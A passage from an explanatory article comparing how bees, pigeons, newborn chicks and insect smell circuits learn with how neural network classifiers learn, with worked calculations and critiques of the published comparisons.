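| Scan | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Whole pattern at 0.1 m/s | 60–63% |
| Lower half at 0.1 m/s | At least 96% |
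| Lower left corner at 0.1 m/s | At least 98% |
| Three times as fast | 70% |
| No movement | 60% |

All these figures are for a distance of 2 cm. From 10 cm, the simulated bees couldn't learn the task. Real bumblebees also come close and scan the lower part of such patterns, and doing the same raised the model's accuracy by more than 30 percentage points without adding neurons. The flight movements described in *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task* may similarly help bees with tasks that seem to need an abstract idea, such as choosing the maze arm that shows a shape above a reference figure.

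The model also learned the faces from the Mainz experiment and, like real bees, failed when the faces were upside down. With 36 lobula cells it still told faces apart better than chance, but 16 were enough only for simpler patterns. Unlike real bees, it completely failed to recognise how four sets of bars, each at a different angle, were arranged in the quarters of a pattern. MaBouDi and colleagues think this task would require longer and more flexible scanning, and perhaps working memory. eLife's editors noted that deliberate simplifications limit the model's biological plausibility.

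These results make it plausible that a bee could recognise patterns with a few dozen well-tuned cells between its eye and its learning centre. They don't show that a bee could learn from few examples, because the model needed 50 to 100 exposures to each pattern for most tasks, after 50,000 scans of other pictures. Nobody tested the model on the four categories in the Canberra maze. One prediction, that bees raised with little to look at should learn patterns less well, would be easy to check in real bees.

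### Pigeons and association

Pigeons live for years, so experimenters can train them for much longer than bees. In 1964 the psychologists Herrnstein and Loveland rewarded pigeons for pecking when a slide contained a person, whatever the person's size, clothing or position. They showed about 80 slides per session, or some 800 trials in ten sessions, from a stock of more than 1,200 slides. The birds also responded correctly to slides they had never seen.

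Herrnstein later distinguished five levels of sorting, which Benard and colleagues apply to bees. An animal may (1) recognise one stimulus, (2) learn a list of stimuli by rote, (3) extend a category to new items that look similar, (4) group items that look different but have the same consequences, or (5) learn relations between such groups. Sorting new photographs of people needs at least the third level, and so does the Canberra task if the bees weren't relying on memories of the test pictures. Most of the bees in the Monet and Picasso experiment showed no more than the second level.

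Pigeons did better than honeybees with paintings by Monet and Picasso. Scienceline's *Impressionist or cubist?* (2012) compares the two species because both can tell the painters apart. But when Watanabe and colleagues trained pigeons on paintings by each artist in 1995, the birds also sorted unfamiliar ones correctly. They grouped Cézanne and Renoir with Monet, and Braque and Matisse with Picasso. Turning the paintings upside down disrupted the pigeons' choices for Monet but not for Picasso.

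In 2015, Levenson and colleagues trained pigeons to tell benign from malignant breast tissue in microscope images, a task that people study for years. The birds' accuracy rose from chance (50%) to about 85% after roughly two weeks of daily sessions. They did about as well on images they hadn't seen, and pooling the answers of several birds raised accuracy to 99%. With suspicious masses in mammograms, however, the pigeons learned the training images but failed on new ones, and only this failure showed that they had memorised the training images.

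Edward Wasserman, a psychologist at the University of Iowa who also worked on the breast tissue experiment, has argued that pigeons and neural networks share a mechanism, association corrected by error. In the simplest version, an animal adds up the strengths of all the features it sees to get an expected reward. After each trial, it changes the strength of every feature that was present:

change in strength = learning rate × (actual reward − expected reward)

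Suppose two features each have a strength of 0.3, so the bird expects 0.6 when it sees both. If it gets a full reward of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, each strength rises by 0.04. Engineers use the same formula to train a one-layer network. Learning this way requires no concept of a person or a tumour, and it usually takes many trials because each one changes the strengths only slightly.

The shared rule explains how a pigeon and a network might both improve with practice, but not where their features come from. A bird that starts with features suited to natural scenes could learn in far fewer trials than a network that starts from raw pixels, even if both follow the rule exactly. Wasserman's argument therefore doesn't settle which is the better learner.

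### The classifier on the other side of the comparison

Guicost chose CIFAR-FS for the machine task because its pictures were about as coarse as those the bees saw. It is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in a hundred categories, such as cats and airplanes. Published scores for five-way one-shot classification ranged from about 70% to 90%. Guicost wanted a network close to the bees in accuracy, so that the two could be compared on computation, and chose the one with the lowest score listed in December 2020. Lee and colleagues had published this network in 2019, and it scored 72.8%. The comparison therefore does not measure how well the best classifiers of the time performed.

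Lee and colleagues' network computes features for the five labelled pictures and fits straight boundaries between them with the widest possible margin. It then computes the new picture's features and checks which side of each boundary they fall on. Its designers had trained the feature stage on many small tasks of the same kind, using tens of thousands of labelled pictures from other categories, until the features worked well for categories outside the training set. The bees had also practised matching, but on only four pictures.

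The bees chose among four options and the network among five. Signal detection theory offers an independent check on guicost's conversion, mentioned earlier, of the bees' 60% to about 55% for five options. Suppose each option gives the learner an impression of how well it fits, the right option's impression is stronger by d′ on average, and the learner picks the strongest. With n options, the probability of a correct choice is

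P = ∫ φ(x − d′) × Φ(x)^(n−1) dx

where φ is the bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability that a wrong option's impression is weaker than x. All n − 1 wrong options have to be weaker for the choice to be correct. With four options, a score of 60% requires a d′ of about 1.15, and the same d′ gives 54% with five. Guicost's conversion therefore holds up.

The formula can also estimate how the network would score on the bees' four-option test. The network's score of 72.8% with five options corresponds to a d′ of about 1.77, which would give 77% with four. That is some 17 percentage points above the bees' score, assuming the pictures were equally hard. Guicost thinks the bees' pictures were somewhat harder, because the two flower categories look so alike.

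A commenter on the post suggested that bees sometimes just want to do something else, so they might be able to classify with 90% accuracy but choose correctly only 60% of the time. That would require them to choose at random on 46% of visits. If their underlying accuracy were 77%, the same as the network's, they would have to choose at random on 33%. Neither share is absurd, since the bees scored only 60% even when the right picture was identical to the sample. If attentive bees always matched identical pictures correctly, that score would mean they chose at random on 53% of visits. At the same rate of random choices, a similar score in the category tests would mean that attentive bees hardly ever confused the categories. Poor resolution would explain the same scores without any inattention. Repeating the experiment with larger pictures would help to separate the two explanations, because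 scores should rise only if the bees had trouble seeing.

Setting the results side by side also shows how little the training behind them has in common:

| Learner and task | Training before the test | Options | Score on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybees, four natural categories | About 80 rewarded visits | 4 | About 60% |
| Honeybees, faces | More than 50 visits, then about 100 choices | 2 | Above chance, but always with the same photograph of the target |
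| Pigeons, breast tissue | About two weeks of daily sessions | 2 | About 85% |
| Lee and colleagues' network, everyday objects | Tens of thousands of labelled pictures | 5 | 72.8% |

Guicost concludes that bees are orders of magnitude more sample-efficient. This is true if we count only the pictures each learner saw while training for the task.

### Image classifiers since 2021

The network's 72.8% is now mainly of historical interest. When a reader asked whether the task could be solved with such small pictures, guicost answered that the best models already reached about 90%. Under the signal detection model, 90% with five options corresponds to about 92% with four, far above the bees' score.

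Pretraining on pictures from the internet has since changed what such scores measure. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with captions. Given only the category names and no labelled examples, it could sort the CIFAR pictures into all 100 categories with about 78% accuracy, where chance is 1%. By the formula above, that would correspond to about 97% with five options. Researchers who study CLIP and its successors therefore usually test the models on every category in a dataset at once, often a hundred or more, with between one and sixteen labelled examples of each.

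Even these harder tests may mostly measure what a model saw in pretraining. *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks* (2025) argues that CLIP had already seen most of the standard datasets. It used a technique called unlearning to remove a model's knowledge of the test categories, then gave the model a few labelled examples as usual. Accuracy fell by an average of 55% across 13 methods. Unlearning can also damage a model in other ways, so some of that loss may not reflect missing knowledge of the categories. Still, a drop this large is a strong reason not to treat a high few-shot score as a sign of fast learning.

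A pretrained classifier would probably beat the Canberra bees easily on accuracy if given the same sixteen pictures at 20 by 20 pixels. But it would already have been trained on thousands of flowers and landscapes, so abstract patterns made for the experiment would be a better test of sample efficiency. Bees can learn such patterns within a few dozen visits, and researchers could give a network the same patterns in the same order, with the same number of rewards.

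## Learning to see from the same experience: newborn chicks and neural networks

Even if researchers showed a bee and a network the same patterns in the same order, they would not know everything the bee had seen before the experiment. Controlled rearing removes most of this uncertainty. Researchers raise an animal from birth or hatching in surroundings where they choose and record everything it sees, then give a network nearly the same visual experience.

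This design gives the animal and the network the same visual experience and the same test, so it is a much better way to check the claim that neural networks are "data hungry", meaning that they need far more data than animals to learn the same thing. The usual evidence for that claim is that well-known classifiers trained on millions of photographs, while newborn animals recognise objects within days. But the number of pictures engineers gave a network isn't the number it needed, and most of those pictures showed categories that the animal never had to learn. Justin Wood and Samantha Wood at Indiana University have run a series of experiments with newborn chicks based on this design.

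### Raising a chick with one object

Chicks can walk on the day they hatch and can grow up without a parent. They also imprint, becoming attached to an object they see in their first few days and trying to stay near it. Researchers can therefore test recognition without food rewards by recording which of two objects a chick stays near.

Most of the network studies use an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013. Its 35 chicks hatched in darkness, and researchers with night-vision goggles moved each one to its own white chamber, with a screen on each of two opposite walls. For the first week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one about 8 cm across. The object turned back and forth through 60° every six seconds, so the chick never saw its other sides. Each chick saw one of two objects from one of two ranges of viewpoint, which made four rearing conditions.

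In the second week, each chick took a 20-minute test every hour, with its own object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. The tests covered 12 viewpoint ranges, 11 of them new, 14 times each. A trial counted as correct if the chick spent more time near its own object. Wood and Wood (2024) report in *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* that, for 11 of these chicks, the unfamiliar object always appeared from the angle at which the chick had seen its own object. In tests with new views, this made the unfamiliar object closer, pixel by pixel, to what the chick had seen before, so a chick that compared raw images would have chosen wrongly.

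In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) report that the chicks were right on 79% of trials with the familiar view and 69% with new views. Across all 12 viewpoint ranges, they were right about 70% of the time, where chance is 50%.

### From the chamber to the network

Lee and colleagues built a virtual copy of the chamber in a game engine, the software that runs 3D video games. They moved a simulated agent around it at random and recorded pictures from a camera on its head. They kept only the pictures that showed the object, which left 10,000 for each rearing condition, at 64 by 64 pixels. Later studies recorded 80,000 per condition. In those studies, the agent walked to random places while looking at the object, then turned its head in all directions for about ten seconds. Each network started with random weights and trained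 without labels on pictures from only one rearing condition.

Lee and colleagues trained convolutional networks, mostly by matching altered copies of each picture, as in Galan-Cuenca and colleagues' training without labels. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, instead matched views that were close in time. Two views a fraction of a second apart usually show the same thing, so their method makes the features of each frame more similar to those of the next two frames and less similar to those of other frames. At ten frames a second, these three frames cover 300 milliseconds, a window they chose because neurons keep firing for 100 to 400 milliseconds after an image appears.

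For each frame, the loss is

loss = −ln [(e^(s₁/τ) + e^(s₂/τ)) / Σ e^(sₖ/τ)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the frame's similarities to the next two frames, the sum covers all the other frames in the batch, and τ is a constant set to 0.5. Suppose a batch contains five other frames, all equally similar to the current one. The fraction is then 2/5 and the loss is 0.92. If training raises the similarities of the next two frames to 0.9 and 0.8 and lowers those of the other three to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.75 and the loss falls to 0.29.

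Every frame from the chamber shows the same object or the bare surroundings, so a network trained with this rule can't directly learn to tell two objects apart. The rule even separates views of the same object if they are further apart in time. But the network can learn features that change smoothly as the agent or the object moves, and these features may also work for new views.

Pandey and colleagues applied the rule to vision transformers, which are reputed to need more data than convolutional networks. A vision transformer cuts each picture into patches (64 in this study) and learns which ones to combine. A convolutional network has a useful built-in assumption that nearby pixels belong together, but a transformer has to learn this from its training pictures.

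A trained network has no attachment to its object and can't walk towards it. The researchers therefore froze its weights and added a readout, a simple classifier that separates the two objects' features with a straight boundary. They usually trained this readout on labelled pictures from 11 of the 12 viewpoint ranges and tested it on the remaining one.

### Scores on both sides

In the 2021 study, the convolutional networks that learned from altered copies did about as well as the chicks, even when the readout was trained on only one range of viewpoint. Lee and colleagues also tested a network trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs, which beat the chicks by only 4.9 percentage points with the same sparse readout.

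The 2023 transformers matched or beat the chicks when the readout had 11 ranges. Their scores rose steadily as the number of training pictures increased from zero to 80,000, and the larger transformers didn't need more pictures than the medium-sized ones. A second kind of transformer, which learns by filling in video that is 90% hidden, also matched the chicks. Convolutional networks that learned from closeness in time scored 7.3% higher than the main transformers, probably because of their built-in assumption about nearby pixels.

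Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, compared a wider range of networks with the same 35 chicks. Five ways of training a convolutional network on 10,000 pictures gave scores from 68.5% to 82.6%. The paper proposes that visual systems are "space-time fitters", general-purpose learners that gradually adjust their many connections to fit how views change across space and time. It also reports scores for networks that had not trained at all:

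| Learner | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, 34 layers, altered copies | 76.1% | 80.3% |
| Convolutional network, 10 layers, altered copies | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Convolutional network, 4 layers, closeness in time | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| Chicks | Not tested | About 70% |

The 34-layer network outscored the chicks before it had learned anything from the chamber. Even random features keep some information about a picture, and a readout trained on enough labelled examples can use it. Matching the chicks' score is therefore poor evidence that a network learned to see from the chicks' visual experience. The improvement from training is better evidence, especially for the four-layer network, which started close to chance and gained almost 25 points.

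The chicks' 70% may also be too low a target. A chick that recognises its object may still wander off or go to look at the new one. If the chicks always recognised the familiar view, their 79% score on it means they ignored the objects on about 42% of trials. At the same rate of inattention, their 69% on new views corresponds to about 83% accuracy when they were paying attention, close to the score of the best of the five training methods. The real figure is probably lower, since the chicks may sometimes have failed to recognise even the familiar view.

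### What the readout was told

The readout learned from 11,000 labelled pictures of both objects. A chick got no labels and had never seen the unfamiliar object before the test week. When the readout was trained on 11 viewpoint ranges, its training also included views from several sides of the range it was tested on, while the chick had to generalise from a single range. Training the readout on one range removes this advantage, but it still gets labelled pictures of both objects.

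Pandey and colleagues reply in the 2024 paper that a readout gives the network no new information and only measures how its existing features are arranged. Neuroscientists use the same method to find out what a group of neurons represents. This is a good reply if we are asking whether the features contain enough information to separate the objects. It is weaker if we are comparing the network with a chick's behaviour, because the chick had to choose an object without being told which was which.

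They also ran a test without labels. They attached a decoder to the frozen network and trained the decoder to redraw pictures of the one object from the chamber. They then tested it with pictures of both objects and counted the object it redrew more accurately as the one it recognised. In the 2023 study, a transformer chose correctly in 62.1% of 576 comparisons, which is clearly better than chance but below the chicks' 70%.

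The 2024 paper repeated this test with more networks and compared average errors instead of counting correct choices. The average error was smaller for the familiar object in the convolutional network and three of the four transformers, but the difference was not statistically significant in the largest transformer. The differences were small. For the convolutional network, the reported t of 9.0 with about 2,400 pictures of each object implies a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors follow bell curves, comparing one picture of each object would identify the familiar one about 57% of the time. A chick has 20 minutes to look at both objects, and a network that averaged over many pictures might do better too. Still, on the test most like the chicks', the evidence that networks match chicks is much weaker than the scores with a labelled readout suggest.

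### Two hours of video and a week of life

Pandey and colleagues roughly estimate the chicks' data by assuming that a visual system learns from a new picture every 100 milliseconds. A chick that sleeps half the time would then take in about 3 million pictures in its first week. At the same rate, the networks' 80,000 pictures amount to 2.2 hours of video, or about four hours of a chick's life including sleep. By this estimate, the chick had about 38 times as much data as the networks.

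However, the networks went through their pictures 100 times, for a total of 8 million presentations, more than twice the chick's total. Lee and colleagues' networks went through 10,000 pictures 500 times, for 5 million presentations, and they saw altered copies instead of exact repeats. The right count depends on how much a learner gains from seeing nearly the same thing again. The chick's pictures were repetitive too, since its object turned back and forth about 50,000 times while it was awake. Most of the variety in the chick's pictures had to come from its own movements.

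Neither count measures how efficiently the chicks learned, because they were tested only after a full week and might have learned enough in a day or an hour. The best convolutional network's accuracy levelled off at around 20,000 pictures, or 33 minutes of video, but we can't tell how that compares with chicks without a similar learning curve for them. Researchers could get one by testing separate groups of chicks after different amounts of time with the object. The experiments suggest that networks can learn useful features from no more visual experience than the chicks had, but they don't show that networks learn them as quickly.

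The chicks' experience also continued during the tests. By the end of the second week, a chick had spent more than four and a half hours in tests with each new view. The researchers began testing after the sensitive period for imprinting, partly to limit such learning. Scores from only the first test of each view would show whether the delay was enough.

### How hard is the test?

The networks had to tell apart two objects on a plain white background, which is much easier than finding an object in a natural scene. Pandey and colleagues defend the task by pointing out that changing the viewpoint on one object can alter the image more than swapping in the other object does. They concede that chicks and networks may recognise a small part of the object that looks similar from many angles, rather than its whole three-dimensional shape.

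One of their own experiments suggests that the test doesn't distinguish very well between good and bad training data. They trained the same kinds of network on video from head-mounted cameras that people wore in everyday life. These networks did about as well as the ones trained in the bare chamber, with some better, some worse and some no different. Pandey and colleagues conclude that seeing many views matters more than seeing many objects. But a test that was too easy would give the same result, and some of these networks achieved much of their score before any training.

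The pattern of mistakes is more informative than the average score. Of the 12 ranges of viewpoint, mostly the same ones were hard for different chicks. Nearly all the networks that learned from closeness in time matched the average chick's pattern about as well as individual chicks did, or better. But with only 12 data points, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.87. Some views may also be hard for any learner, for example because they hide the part that distinguishes the two objects.

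Changing the background makes the task much harder. In *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation* (2024), chicks grew up with one object on one background and then had to recognise it on new backgrounds and from new viewpoints. Artificial chicks with several learning algorithms trained in a virtual copy of the chamber. All the real chicks succeeded, but the artificial chicks all failed because they had learned the object together with its background. The artificial chicks had to learn how to act as well as how to see, so their failure may not be entirely visual. It is still good evidence against a general claim that networks learn as much as chicks from the same surroundings.

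### Learning from line drawings

Wood and Wood raised 12 chicks with a moving line drawing of an object and compared them with 11 chicks that had seen the same kind of object with normal colour and shading. They tested each group with the kind of picture it had grown up with. All 11 chicks in the normal group recognised their object. The line-drawing group scored at chance overall, despite more than 100 hours with the drawing. A second experiment, with ten chicks in each group and an object that turned through a full circle, gave a similar result.

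Some of the chicks did learn from the drawings. Four of the 12 scored above chance individually, and the six raised with one of the two drawings scored above chance as a group. Adult chimpanzees and pigeons can recognise objects in line drawings, but they have already had plenty of experience with real objects.

*Common visual learning constraints in transformers and newborn brains* (2024) repeated the experiment with networks that learned from closeness in time. Much like the chicks, transformers learned to recognise normal objects but failed with line drawings, while convolutional networks learned from both. This makes transformers look like the better model of a chick, because many different learners can pass an easy test, but fewer would share the chicks' failure. However, convolutional networks had matched the chicks' mistakes across the 12 viewpoints, so the two results favour slightly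 different conclusions.

The convolutional networks' success is the more striking result for the "data hungry" dispute, because they learned from pictures that were not enough for most of the chicks. How much data a learner needs therefore depends on what the data contain, and a chick isn't always the more efficient learner.

### What the researchers built in

The networks started with random weights, but people chose the architecture, the time window and the loss. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025), in *Computational origins of shape perception*, tested how much some of these choices matter. They trained networks on 80,000 pictures of a single object in a virtual chamber, then measured whether the networks grouped new objects by shape or by colour. The shape score is the average similarity between the features of objects with the same shape, and the colour score does the same for colour. The table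 shows the results for a medium-sized transformer and a convolutional network:

| Training pictures | Transformer, shape / colour | Convolutional network, shape / colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 / 0.90 | 0.18 / 0.78 |
| Free movement, frames in order | 0.84 / 0.06 | 0.97 / 0.03 |
| No head movements | 0.27 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.03 |
| Free movement, frames shuffled | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.84 |

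The transformer needed varied views to learn about shape, but the convolutional network could learn without them because of its built-in assumptions. Neither network learned to group by shape when the frames were shuffled. This is expected, because their learning rule treats neighbouring frames as the same thing, and shuffling makes the neighbours random. The result shows that this rule needs frames in order, but a different rule might not.

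These networks also had help from altered copies of the pictures, including grey ones and ones with changed colours. A network that has to treat such copies as the same thing is practically being told to ignore colour. When Pandey and colleagues trained transformers on video from people's head cameras without these two alterations, the transformers continued to group objects by colour. (The 2023 transformers had learned the easier task, recognising one object from new angles, without any altered copies.)

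Pandey and colleagues answer that eyes can do the same job. About 95% of the light receptors in the human retina are rods, which don't detect colour, and the colour receptors are densest at the centre. When they passed the video through a simulated retina with colour only in a small central area, all but the smallest transformer learned to group by shape. This answer is reasonable for humans but may not apply to chicks, because chickens have more colour receptors than rods. The paper claims only that these ingredients are sufficient for learning about shape, not necessary.

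The same distinction affects what the experiments show about innate knowledge. In 2013, Justin Wood concluded that newborn brains already contain machinery for recognising objects from any angle. He and his co-authors withdrew this conclusion in the 2024 paper, arguing that because networks could learn the task from the chicks' visual experience, there is no need to assume anything more than a general ability to learn from how views change over time. But a network's ability to learn something from a chick's experience doesn't prove that the chick learned it that way. Evolution may have given the chick a head start that it didn't strictly need, and retinal activity before hatching may also have provided some training. In a conference talk, Samantha Wood (2026) attributes perceptual abilities to general-purpose networks combined with specialised bodies, which leaves evolution an important role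 in shaping the eyes and movements that supply the data.

All of these studies come from one research group, and the three main comparisons from 2021 to 2024 use the same chicks and the same two objects. The group has published the code and data for its 2023 transformers, so other researchers can easily check those network results. Checking the chick results would require new birds, preferably with more objects and tests that begin well before the end of the first week.

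## Learning smells from few examples: insect circuits and engineered noses

The chick experiments could not show how much a newborn's brain contributes before it sees anything, partly because nobody has mapped a chick's visual system in enough detail. The insect sense of smell is easier to study part by part. Its circuit is small, researchers know most of its wiring in the fruit fly, and engineers have copied its design in programs that learn from a few labelled examples. By changing one part of such a program at a time, they can find out what each part contributes.

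### From an odour to a few active cells

A fruit fly has many types of odour receptor, and one odour usually activates several of them to different degrees, so the brain receives a pattern of strong and weak signals. *How to decipher smells like a fruit fly*, from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes what happens next. Projection neurons carry the signals further into the brain, while local neurons adjust them to a common range. The projection neurons connect at random to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body. A neuron called the APL then inhibits the Kenyon cells, silencing about 95% of them. The remaining 100 or so pass their signals to output neurons, which influence the fly's behaviour.

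*Seemingly Redundant Modules Enhance Robust Odor Learning in Fruit Flies* (2025) lists three features of this circuit as critical for telling odours apart: the large expansion, the sparse connections and the resulting sparse activity. Its model starts with 50 receptor neurons, so a fly with 2,000 Kenyon cells would spread their signals over 40 times as many cells. Random wiring also needs only a short rule, which fits easily in a genome.

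In the simplest models, learning changes only the connections from Kenyon cells to output neurons. When an odour comes with a reward or a label, the connections from active Kenyon cells to the matching output neuron grow stronger, while those from silent cells do not change. In real flies, learning often weakens connections instead, but the change still depends on which Kenyon cells are active.

### Two similar odours

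A toy circuit shows how this separates odours. It has six receptor types and 20 Kenyon cells, one for each possible set of three types. Each Kenyon cell adds up its three signals, and inhibition silences all but the two cells with the highest totals.

| | Receptor 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Active Kenyon cells (totals) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odour A | 9 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1-2-3 (22) and 1-2-4 (19) |
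| Odour B | 7 | 9 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1-2-4 (22) and 1-2-5 (19) |

Cosine similarity measures how alike two such patterns are. It is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the patterns' lengths as vectors, and equals 1 for patterns with the same proportions. For the receptor signals of A and B it is 163/180, or about 0.91. For the totals in all 20 Kenyon cells it rises to 0.98, so expansion alone does not separate the odours. After inhibition, each odour has two active cells, one of which is shared, and the similarity falls to 0.5.

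Suppose the circuit is exposed to each odour once, and the connections from the active cells to that odour's output neuron change from 0 to 1. A second sniff of odour A is never quite the same as the first, and the receptors now give 9, 6, 7, 2, 1 and 3. The active cells are 1-2-3 and 1-3-6. Output neuron A receives one signal and output neuron B receives none, so the circuit identifies the odour correctly after a single example. One example is enough because the wiring and the inhibition had already separated the odours, leaving only a few connections to set. It would not have been enough if the second sniff had activated two different cells from the first.

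### Why a new odour overwrites little

If each odour activates 100 of a fly's 2,000 Kenyon cells, two unrelated odours share about five active cells by chance (100 × 100/2,000). If each odour activated half of the cells, the two would share about 500 of their 1,000. With sparse activity, learning about a new odour therefore changes few of the connections that an older memory depends on, even if both odours lead to the same output neuron. Shen, Dasgupta and Navlakha (2021), in *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies*, credit this combination of sparse codes and associative learning with reducing interference between memories. In a model with a separate output neuron for each odour, learning a new odour doesn't change the connections to the older output neurons.

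Conventional networks have no such protection. Engineers usually train them by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all of them. If a network learns two odours and then trains only on two others, nothing in the new training penalises mistakes on the old odours, so the network can forget them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Making the weights harder to change would protect old memories but slow new learning. Zou, Zang and Ji (2025), in *Structural features of the fly olfactory circuit mitigate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, argue that the fly's circuit eases this conflict.

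Memories can still interfere with each other even when none are overwritten. If a new odour shares active cells with an old one, the new odour's output neuron will also respond to the old odour, and will respond more strongly as it gains connections. Juny Pina, Greatorex and Chicca (2026, *Online gas classification at the edge*) found signs of this in a program that used the same plan to recognise carbon monoxide, ethylene and methane. With a fast learning rate, the program's accuracy peaked at 88.6% after 105 exposures, then fell as training continued. With a learning rate ten times lower, it took 375 exposures to reach a similar peak.

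### A moth's circuit learns to read digits

Delahunt and Kutz (2018), in *Putting a bug in ML*, tested whether such a circuit is useful for anything besides smell. Their program, MothNet, simulates the smell circuit of a hawk moth, which needs roughly 8 to 10 samples to learn a new odour. They replaced the odour signals with 85 pixels from pictures of handwritten digits and added ten output neurons, one for each digit. MothNet received no information about which pixels were next to each other.

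They compared it with four standard methods. Nearest-neighbour classification copies the label of the most similar training pictures, and a support-vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin between categories. The other two were an ordinary neural network and a convolutional one, and only the convolutional network received the complete pictures. With fewer than ten training examples of each digit, MothNet did much better than all four, and with ten it was still slightly ahead. But its average accuracy levelled off at about 75%, and the standard methods overtook it when given between 30 and 100 examples per digit. With the full training set of about 6,000 complete pictures of each digit, such methods can exceed 99%.

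These results depend on how Delahunt and Kutz read MothNet's answer. The simpler way is to choose the digit whose output neuron responds most strongly. Their more successful way used 150 further labelled digits, 15 of each, to measure how every output neuron typically responded to every digit. A new picture then went to the digit whose typical responses it matched best. They also compared both versions with networks that had pretrained on 24,000 handwritten characters, giving each system one training example per category:

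| One-shot task | MothNet, strongest output | MothNet, with the extra labelled set | A pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 unfamiliar characters | 57% | 76% | 82% |
| 20 unfamiliar characters | 31% | 65% | 58% |
| 10 digits | 47% | 72% | 44% (estimate) |

MothNet scored 72% on digits after training on one example of each, but the complete procedure used 16 labelled examples per digit. The extra labels were of little use by themselves, since an untrained MothNet scored only about 15% with them. But the standard methods didn't get these labels, and with 16 training examples per digit they would have nearly caught up. The version of MothNet that chose the strongest output allows a fairer comparison. It beat the ordinary neural network with one example per digit and roughly matched it with more, up to 100. MothNet's advantage in learning from few examples is therefore smaller than its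 best scores suggest, though it needed no pretraining.

Delahunt and Kutz also varied parts of the circuit and found that accuracy was highest when 5% to 20% of the cells in the large middle layer responded to a picture. With more active cells, training strengthened connections that many digits had in common, and an output neuron began to respond to all of those digits. With fewer, the neuron responded unreliably to different pictures of the same digit. The best range is close to the 5% to 15% that biologists commonly observe in living brains, which suggests that evolution may have led to a similar compromise.

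At a biologically realistic learning rate, MothNet's accuracy rose from about 35% to over 60% when it was shown a single training picture several times, much as an animal keeps sniffing an odor. Five presentations were enough for the full gain. With an unrealistically high learning rate, it reached 75% after one example but gained nothing from further examples, because its connections had already reached their maximum or minimum strength. The realistic version needed about 20 examples and ended slightly higher.

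### Spi-Fly

In 2026 Kevin Max, Yang Shen and colleagues at the Okinawa institute published Spi-Fly, a smaller copy of the fly's circuit, in *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering*. It turns sensor readings into brief pulses and sends them through sparse random connections to a middle layer, which had 1,000 cells in the main experiments. These cells compete until only a few remain active, and the connection from a cell to the correct output grows stronger when both are active.

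The Brighter Side of News' *Fruit fly-inspired AI learns smells quickly with far less memory* describes the two tests of Spi-Fly. The first used 200 recordings of ten gases from an array of 72 sensors, and Spi-Fly reached its best accuracy after three exposures to each gas. The second used 450 synthetic traces of 18 odours, modelled on five types of fruit fly receptor, and Spi-Fly needed only one exposure. Backpropagation needed about 70 exposures on the gas recordings, according to TecnoAndroid's *Spi-Fly, l'algoritmo ispirato al moscerino che fiuta gli odori*.

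Spi-Fly reached its peak accuracy early, but on the synthetic data, conventional training eventually became more accurate after repeated exposure. An exposure can also reuse an earlier recording. With 200 recordings of ten gases, there are about 20 per gas, so 70 exposures must include many repeats. The comparison shows that Spi-Fly needed fewer passes through the data, but not how many different recordings backpropagation would have needed.

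The evidence on forgetting is clearer. The team taught Spi-Fly two odours at a time and then tested it on all the odours it had learned so far. It did about as well as when it learned them all together, whereas a comparable network trained with backpropagation ended only slightly above chance. Adding a standard technique for protecting old connections did not significantly help that network.

Spi-Fly's capacity is limited mostly by noise. A layer of 100 cells with five active at a time has about 75 million possible combinations, but the same odour rarely activates exactly the same cells twice. TecnoAndroid reports that the current version should manage a few hundred odours, depending on how similar they are. Spi-Fly did better than EPL net, a smell-learning network that Thomas Cleland, a psychologist at Cornell University, helped design. Cleland disputes this comparison, arguing that the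 two networks model different layers of the olfactory system and suit different kinds of noise.

The gas recordings may also have made the task easier than it looks. *Rapid online learning and robust recall in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (2019) used data from 72 sensors in a wind tunnel, and *Limitations in odour recognition and generalisation in a neuromorphic olfactory circuit* (2023) criticised those data. Sensor readings drift slowly over time, and the experimenters had not presented the gases in random order, so a program could identify a gas from the state of the sensors on the day. In one check, the 2019 network identified toluene from readings taken five seconds before any gas entered the tunnel.

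Spi-Fly's recordings probably come from the same collection, since the numbers of sensors, gases and repetitions match. If they do, part of its success after three exposures could come from drift, unless the team corrected for it. Backpropagation could have used the same drift, but the methods might rank differently on real smells. The synthetic data don't have this problem.

### What sets the ceiling

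Built-in structure helps early because it leaves less to learn from examples. It could also limit later accuracy if it loses information that a more flexible learner would have kept. Spi-Fly's later accuracy may be limited because it never adjusts the connections into its middle layer, but the simple learning rule at its output could equally be the cause.

Juny Pina and colleagues' results help to separate these explanations, because they gave the same sensor readings to several methods. They trained each method on 600 presentations of gas and tested it on 300 others, first with single gases and then with two-gas mixtures included:

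| Method | Single gases | With mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse code, simple readout with one-bit weights | 88.1% | 64.5% |
| Same sparse code, readout trained step by step to reduce its error, with 64-bit weights | 95.2% | 79.1% |
| Support-vector machine, straight boundaries | 92.3% | 56.3% |
| Support-vector machine, curved boundaries | 94.0% | 80.0% |

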